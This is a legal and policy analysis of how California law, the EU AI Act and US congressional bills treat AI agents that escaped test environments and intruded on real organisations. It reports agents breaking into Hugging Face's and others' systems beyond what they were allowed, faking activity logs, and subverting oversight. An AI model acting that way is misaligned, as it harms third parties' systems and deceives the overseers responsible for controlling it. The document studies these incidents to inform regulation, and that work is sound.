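OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test logs. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, described them at the August hearing. An outside company that ran the tests had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, while Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. The organisations' names closely resembled the example names in the test.

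Guru stressed that Claude had not broken out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment. She said the models believed they were still inside the exercise. If so, these cases are much closer to an agent following its instructions against the wrong target. A request test gives an uncertain result because the testers asked for a break-in, but not at those organisations. A crime-if-human test is uncertain too, because a person who honestly believed a real server was part of an authorised exercise might lack the intent that hacking offences require. SB 53's deception clause fits poorly because a model that is mistaken about its surroundings is not necessarily deceiving anyone.

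One of the models involved was not a frontier model, according to Guru, so SB 53's incident rules would not have covered its actions, no matter how much harm they caused. She suggested that legislators consider lowering the threshold of 10^26 training operations. The four break-in scenarios help explain why, since a wholesaler whose systems an agent has entered has the same problem whether the agent's model is above or below that threshold.

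Snow told the hearing that Meta had also disclosed an intrusion into another business's systems. Mission Local later cited Reuters reporting that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not previously disclosed. Mission Local found that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to look. The companies also chose what to disclose and when, so the known cases are a poor basis for estimating how often such incidents happen.

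### California's investigation and lawsuit

California was able to investigate despite its narrow reporting rules. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can require far more detail than an incident report, but the state must first know there is something to investigate. It knew about this incident because both companies had disclosed it publicly.

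A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The document says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI describes the prototype as an internal model that it never planned to release. The difference matters under laws whose duties depend on deployment.

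California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Neither accusation requires the state to prove that the breach was a critical safety incident.

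### The amendments OpenAI requested

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* sets out the request. OpenAI wanted the law to:

- cover frontier models while they are still in training or evaluation;
- require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information belonging to that party;
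- strengthen cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so that models cannot circumvent a developer's internal controls.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident would cover the Hugging Face breach. It requires no injury, deception or catastrophic risk, and the word "could" lets it cover failed attempts. It also doesn't depend on who requested the conduct or how closely anyone was watching.

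The definition would still not cover a model that escaped its test environment without threatening anyone else's data, or one that falsified logs inside OpenAI. It might also not cover an attack that destroyed a company's records without exposing them, since the wording refers to confidential information. The amendment concerns models in training or evaluation, so it would apply to the wholesaler break-in that involved no user, but not to the one in which a customer's agent took a shortcut.

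A developer could detect a break-in, as the amendment requires, and still have no duty to tell the state unless the Legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. On 3 August, the chief executive of Hugging Face had called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

Arnold and Llerena would also go further than OpenAI by basing the duty to report on whether an event is likely to change what the government or public understands about the risks. Such events could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. Such a broad rule would be hard to enforce with large penalties, but they think it is reasonable because so little is required in a report. They would also let an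 agency adjust the categories as the government learns which events matter.

### Whose interests the amendments serve

Critics suspected that OpenAI was trying to benefit from its own mistake. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed Darren Kimura, whose company sells systems for controlling AI. Kimura said the cost of extra staff, monitoring and internal reviews could create a "moat" that protects established companies from smaller competitors. When OpenAI opposed state rules in 2025, it told Newsom that large firms could absorb such costs but early-stage companies often could not.

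The effect on competition would depend on which companies the amendments covered. If the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, as SB 53's heaviest duties do, they would mostly affect OpenAI's large rivals. If they applied to every frontier developer, Kimura's concern would be stronger. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. That seems right, because a company's motives justify examining the wording of its proposal closely but don't justify rejecting a useful rule.

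Calvin, who has criticised OpenAI's record on SB 53, welcomed the specific request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that OpenAI confirming it helps. The request came in the final days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

The Legislature approved a different bill at the end of August. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would create a framework for independent assessments of the safety risks of AI systems, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). The California Assembly's *SB 813* (2026), a committee analysis dated 1 July, shows that the Senate had passed the bill 31 to 7 before either company made its disclosure, so it was not originally a response to the breach.

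## The European Union's AI Act and agents that leave a test environment

California's officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is still examining whether that breach and Anthropic's three intrusions violated the AI Act, the regulation that has governed AI across the EU since 2024. The Act has no test based on whether a user requested an AI system's action or whether the action would be a crime if a human did it, so the European dispute is mostly about timing. Both companies were testing their models when the intrusions happened, and the Act excludes much of what a developer does before release.

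### Autonomy as part of the definition

*Article 3* of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. *Recital 12*, one of the explanatory notes before the articles, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", which even a spam filter has. Autonomy in this sense helps to distinguish AI from ordinary software, and having it does not make a system more suspect in law.

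Autonomy matters more in Article 14, which requires providers (the Act's word for developers and others who market a system under their own name) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and the provider may have to do more to enable this if the system is more autonomous. Article 14 concerns the system's design, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a human took part in a particular decision. A separate provision of the Act requires the organisation using the system to assign someone competent to oversee it.

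The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model taking a hacking test would not normally be one. Official statements about the breaches can give the impression of a broader duty. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). If the companies broke the Act, they probably broke its separate rules for the most capable models rather than the oversight duty.

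### Systemic risk and loss of control

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Some of these models carry "systemic risk", a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

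Article 55 also requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure. The providers must assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Recital 110 lists examples of these risks and separates intentional misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU therefore recognised unrequested behaviour as a distinct source of danger, but covered it with the same duties as misuse rather than a separate clause.

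The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out these duties in detail. Companies can choose to follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

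Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which dates from the month after the Code, uses the same words. The Code lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible causes.

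This definition is more useful than California's statute, which leaves the phrase undefined, and much easier to satisfy than Bengio and colleagues' definition, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control. The word "or" again makes it unclear whether losing one of the three abilities is enough or all three must be lost. OpenAI could have shut down its test at any time, but its agents spent days attacking a target the company had not chosen, which suggests it could not reliably direct them. If losing one ability is enough, the breach was a loss of control.

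The Commission seems to read it that way. In September its digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said "We have seen many losses of control recently", as quoted in AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records a special meeting of the Act's expert advisers on 9 October to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models". Neither statement is a legal finding, though, and the Code defines loss of control as a risk that companies must manage, not as an offence they commit if it occurs.

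### What signatories must do

A signatory has to write a safety framework, notify the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) and follow it. At least once before releasing a model, it must also complete a full assessment in four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model poses.
2. Analyse each one.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria and risk tiers that the company has set out in its framework.
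4. If they are not acceptable, add safeguards and assess the model again.

Between full assessments, the company must run lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses in advance, such as stages of development, amounts of computing power, or changes in what the model can access. Changes in access are particularly relevant to agents, because the same model becomes more dangerous when someone connects it to a browser or a command line.

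The Code applies these duties throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market, and the framework must take account of the models a company is developing or using as well as those it sells. The planning duty in California's SB 53 has a similar aim. The Code prescribes more of the method, but under both, the company largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

### Which events count as serious incidents

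Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's guidelines apply the same list to models. A single death is enough, and the definition has no equivalent of California's billion-dollar minimum for property damage.

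The Code goes further by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. Its deadlines for a first report run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
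| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply where a company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the event.

The Hugging Face breach fits the five-day category well, and that category doesn't require anyone to show injury, deception or an increased risk of catastrophe. The original break-in at the wholesaler is less certain to qualify, because the theft of one price list may not be "serious". Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* objects more generally that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

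The case for a duty to report is weaker under the Act's own four categories. The strongest argument rests on fundamental rights, which include the protection of personal data, but it depends on whose data the agents reached. A company could therefore have a duty to report under a code it signed voluntarily while denying that the Act required it to report.

The Commission learned of these events before the public did. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials told Reuters on 31 July that both companies had briefed them beforehand. In September, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had also received an incident report about OpenAI agents that had left some 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German site for programmers. It is unclear whether the Act required that report. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which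 gives companies some encouragement to report when they are unsure.

### The exclusions in Article 2

All these duties depend on the Act applying, which two exclusions in Article 2 put in doubt. Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to a system or model that someone has "specifically developed" for scientific research and development, if such work is also the "sole purpose" of putting it into service. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service.

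The scientific exclusion is narrow. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, reads "specifically" and "sole" as limiting it to models that a company builds for science and uses for nothing else. On this reading, a commercial model is not exempt just because a company also uses it for some research. Since the Act never defines scientific research, Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between small-scale experiments under controlled conditions and research aimed at developing a product. By that standard, the exclusion would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault, but not a model that a company uses to speed up the training of its next product.

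Pistillo doubts that the comparison is a strong argument, because some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the CERN particle accelerator, and the GDPR's account of scientific research doesn't mention scale. OpenAI would still find it difficult to use this exclusion, because GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly a purely scientific model. The company has a better argument for the prototype it never intended to release, but relying on the phrase "controlled conditions" would be awkward after an escape.

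Article 2(8) is a much bigger obstacle for the Commission. Both companies were plainly testing, and MLex (2026) describes the models in OpenAI's case as unreleased. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's own guidance, *Scope and objectives*, supports the companies by stating that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation". Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover the tests.

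The exclusion does not cover a model that customers in the EU could already use, so each model's release date matters. OpenAI might argue that it tested special versions with reduced safeguards, which it never sold. The European Commission's guidelines count against that argument because they treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission intends to follow them when it enforces the Act.

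The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The breaches affected real systems such as Hugging Face's servers, but a company whose agents escaped was not running that kind of trial. Still, it would be strange to regulate a developer that deliberately tests a system in the outside world, with precautions, while exempting one that does so by accident and without precautions.

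Research excluded from the Act must still comply with other EU law, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Even if the companies win this argument, data protection law would still apply. National laws against hacking would too, although it would be hard to find a person who intended the intrusion.

### Did the models reach the market anyway?

The Act could apply to internal use of a model if that use counts as placing the model on the market. The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

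Pistillo gives reasoning that could support the Commission. The Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". An agent is a system because someone has combined a model with tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. A company whose European staff use an unreleased coding agent might therefore have to meet all the duties in Article 55.

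Recital 97 also exempts purely internal processes from the duties if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pre-release testing is arguably essential to providing a product, but if that were enough to make the duties apply, the exclusion for testing would cover almost nothing.

This argument is reasonably strong for everyday internal use. Pistillo points out that under the opposite reading, the Act would regulate a company's weaker internal systems but exempt its most capable ones. The argument is much less convincing for the breaches, because even Pistillo reads the Act as excluding testing before any deployment, internal or external. The Commission would have to show that the models were already in use inside the company. If the staff and computers were in America, it would also have to address the words "in the Union".

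MLex makes the bolder suggestion that a technology can break out of its test environment and "enter the market on its own". Lagodinsky said the Act would need updating if the exemption proved broad enough to cover such a case. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act could not be read as "creating a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

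This interpretation is persuasive as policy, but it has a serious problem as a reading of the text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The company could say that its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers but that it offered nobody there a model to use.

### The failure of risk assessment

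The theory reported in December avoids this problem by focusing on what the companies did, or failed to do, before the escape. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

A company that sells an advanced model in the EU has a duty to assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks, including risks from its development. Suppose an agent based on the model leaves a test environment that the company had considered secure. Under this theory, the violation would be a poor risk assessment, and the escape would be evidence of it. An exemption for the test itself would not excuse the poor assessment.

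This seems the Commission's best argument, but it has a gap. The duty applies to models on the market and, according to Recital 97, begins only once the provider has placed the model there. A company that never sells a prototype may therefore never have to assess it. The Commission would have to connect the prototype to a model that was on sale, through a shared training run or shared weaknesses in the company's safety framework. The Code would help with the framework, since both companies promised that theirs would take account of models in development. But the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance, and breaking a promise in it does not automatically break the Act.

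An escape also doesn't prove that the assessment was unreasonable, because a careful assessment can still miss something. But signatories to the Code are expected to revise their assessments when they learn of incidents. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular behaviour in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, which is fairly damaging. Anthropic's intrusions, by contrast, began with a contractor's mistake, so the failure may lie in how Anthropic supervised the contractor rather than in how it judged its model.

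### The Commission's powers and its inquiry

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Some news reports mention 7 percent, which is the maximum for other violations of the Act.

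The AI Office appears to have the power to restrict a model's availability on the European market. Article 93 of the Act provides for it, and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists it among the Office's powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex that the Office could not do this and that fines were the limit of its powers. He made a sounder practical point, that a restriction might achieve little if the model remained available online. It would achieve even less against a prototype that was never on sale. For a model in testing, an order to improve containment would be more useful.

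The dates also make it uncertain whether the Commission could impose a fine. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, when the duties were in force but the power to fine was not. A company could argue that the Commission may not punish conduct from before August, when that power began. The Commission could answer that an inadequate risk assessment is a breach until somebody corrects it, so the breach continued after the power to fine began.

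By late August, the Commission had sent its first information requests under the Act. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients. Nemko Digital reports that this larger group received a copyright inquiry, while developers of the most advanced models received questions about security. The security questions covered how developers protect models from theft by people or other AI systems, give outside evaluators access, and monitor models after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

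Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. A formal request gives the Commission more leverage, because it can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer however the argument about testing is resolved. Stanciuc said the Commission also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected organisations based in the EU.

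The Office has few people for this work. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had endorsed a proposal for 100 staff in the safety unit alone. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

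As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not establish that either company broke the law. If the Commission fined one of them, however, it would have to explain, for the first time in a binding act, why the exclusion for testing did not apply. The company could challenge that explanation in the EU's courts.

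## Bills in the US Congress on loss of control

Four federal proposals would give the US government some oversight of AI systems that might escape human control. None had become law by early December 2026, so members of Congress can still change the wording in response to that year's breaches, while the European Commission has to apply a law written before them. The earliest proposal, a 2025 Senate bill, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" so broadly that a chatbot could meet the definition by writing an answer that is too long.

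### A seven-part definition

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test AI systems that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The testers would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". A loss-of-control scenario is one kind of adverse incident, and a system needs to do only one of seven things to produce it:

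| The system... | An ordinary error that might fit |
|---|---|
| "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators" | A chatbot told to write 100 words writes 150 |
| "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators" | A shop's assistant offers a discount that the shop had ruled out |
| "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization" | An agent tidying a settings file resets a spending limit |
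| "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators" | A recipe assistant helps a child with algebra |
| "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators" | A film recommender meant to please viewers learns to maximise clicks |
| "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" | Hard to do by accident, though an agent might crash its own activity log |
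| "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity" | None |

The bill does not define autonomy, and the list contains neither a supervision test nor a crime-if-human test. Most of the list depends on whether a system did what people wanted, so it is a very broad request test. Only the last part requires harm. The definition has no minimum model size, so even the recipe assistant could produce an adverse incident, although the programme would test only the largest systems.

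The word "otherwise" in the last part could support a narrower reading. It suggests that the drafters considered the first six behaviours harmful to humanity too, which would exclude a long answer. But if every part required harm to humanity, the last part would make the other six almost redundant.

The definition's breadth matters less than it would in a state law, because the bill does not require developers to report adverse incidents or fine them for having one. Testers would mainly use the definition to decide what to look for. If they counted every departure from instructions, the estimated probability of a loss-of-control scenario would be close to 100% for almost any system, which would not help Congress distinguish a model that miscounts words from one that disables its monitoring. The department could grade incidents by severity, but the bill does not require it to.

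In the wholesaler example, the shortcut, userless and watched break-ins would all qualify, because no designer or operator intended the agent to enter the wholesaler's computers. The watched break-in would qualify even though an employee was watching. The ordered break-in is less clear, because the manager is arguably an operator and the agent did what the manager asked. But if the developer had forbidden hacking, the agent broke a designer's rule, and breaking either a designer's or an operator's rules is enough. Much successful misuse would therefore count as loss of control, even though a human was directing the system throughout.

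The bill lists "scheming behavior" as a separate kind of adverse incident. The term covers attempts to deceive designers or operators, for example by hiding a system's true capabilities or trying to subvert oversight. The faked activity logs in the Hugging Face breach would fairly clearly qualify. California's deception clause excludes tests designed to elicit deception and requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The Senate bill has neither condition, which is sensible because its programme would mainly run such tests.

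### What the Energy Department could do

Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include a system's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not stop a company from using a model internally. The duty to cooperate begins earlier, when someone takes steps to start training a large enough system, and the daily fine applies whether or not the developer ever releases the system. If the bill had been law in July 2026, the department could have demanded the weights of the prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, but OpenAI would not have had to volunteer that the prototype had broken into Hugging Face.

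A developer would comply by taking part in the programme, even if its system did badly. In that case, the department would send the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but it could not block the system's release on that ground. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

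MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from a research institute that works on extinction risk from AI, welcomed the bill as a foundation for governing AI and found only "a handful of small issues". That judgement is reasonable if the bill's purpose is to collect evidence, but the definition would need much more work before anyone attached a penalty to it.

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of three Senate AI proposals, including a safety bill from Hawley.

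### The FRONTIER Act's duty to report before harm

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the first version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its text is dated 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

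The July text takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53. It does not define autonomy. Instead, the test is whether the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". SB 53 also includes the word "supervision", but the omission probably changes little, since watching an agent could still count as oversight.

The definition of a critical safety incident differs much more. Under the state laws, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. The July text lists "Loss of control of such model" without any condition. It also makes unauthorised access to a model's weights reportable even if no one is injured. Only the category for a catastrophic risk that materialises still requires harm. The deception category keeps California's conditions.

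A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. This 24-hour duty could therefore apply before an agent outside its developer's control hurt anyone, whereas the 24-hour duty in SB 53 generally cannot. Frontier developers of any size could face fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

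*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compared the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. That draft already required no actual harm, so the Hugging Face breach was not the reason the sponsors dropped the harm requirement. The draft also left out the deception category, which the July text restored.

With the harm requirement removed, developers might have to report many events or hardly any, depending on how "loss of control" is interpreted. The July text does not define the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes the broad view that a model that breaks out of its testing sandbox has evaded its developer's control, so the escape would be reportable. But the bill uses "evading control" to describe one route to catastrophic risk, and the incident clause uses a different phrase. A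 company could argue that it had not lost control of an agent that temporarily evaded control if staff could have switched the agent off at any time.

The Hugging Face breach might be reportable under the definition of loss of control in Europe's Code of Practice, but probably not under the stricter one that Bengio and colleagues use. A developer would have 72 hours to decide whether such an incident counts as loss of control, a question that OpenAI declined to answer at California's August hearing. The rulemaking powers listed in the bill's July text do not expressly include defining "loss of control". Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the bill, for instance one that requires a report whenever a model leaves an environment its developer had confined it to.

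### Internal use and emergency orders

Under the July text, a large developer would have to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. The developer would also normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. An incident report would have to state whether internal use was involved.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, an outside assessor licensed by the government. The assessor would examine risks from internal use as well as from released models, and report to the government at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

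According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A developer could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

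To issue an order, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", so an escape from a test would not be enough. The bill defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". As in SB 53, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster, not the disaster itself. Under a literal reading, the Secretary would need to show that such a risk existed today, not that the disaster was close. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. The choice of reading could decide a case like the Hugging Face breach, which might have led to a disaster but did not.

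### Trahan's revised bill

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, so the July wording is evidence of what the sponsors first wanted, but the current version may have different requirements. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the revision as the least prescriptive of three serious frontier AI bills now in Congress. It would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but impose no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on independent verification organisations for testing.

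The revision also leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on incident reporting, auditing and transparency about catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office said it targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws. Developers would have gained a single set of rules in exchange for a broader reporting duty that benefited the public. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

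### The MONITOR Act's approval requirement

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, he had warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that developers were starting to "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents". He wanted legislation to require independent monitors inside every AI company.

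His bill would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues call the bill a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In their comparison, they do not mention the bill defining autonomous behaviour or setting a trigger for incident reports.

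Licensing depends less on such definitions than reporting does. A regulator that must approve a model can consider everything it has seen the model do, including a break-in that fits no statutory category, and can refuse approval without first deciding whether anyone requested the conduct. But a licensing rule that applied only at release would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, and would come too late if an agent broke into a computer during training.

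### The SAFE AI Act's orders on human oversight

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, sponsor the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November, and on 2 December Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a full discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs cited the recent intrusions as a reason to act and complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments".

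According to Hashim and colleagues, the strongest of the three bills would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

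Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups had asked for something similar in a September letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They cited models "escaping human oversight" and called for more examination before internal as well as external deployment. Examining models before internal deployment would close much of the gap that a release-based rule leaves. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an evaluation, which has to happen before its results can be used to approve deployment. The evaluators would therefore need authority over how a company contains its tests as well as what it does with the results.

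The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could decide in advance who must review an agent's work and when they must be able to stop it. Under the state laws, a court might have to decide after a disaster whether there had been meaningful oversight. CAISI would find it harder to specify how much attention reviewers must pay than to set staffing requirements.

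Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people directing the work. CAISI could also require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could use either power even if no model had misbehaved.

The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office includes mandatory incident reporting but does not specify whether developers must report incidents that cause no harm. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text. The draft has one Republican backer. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. If the draft is enacted, the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would do so after 18 months.

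## Liability for harm that no person ordered

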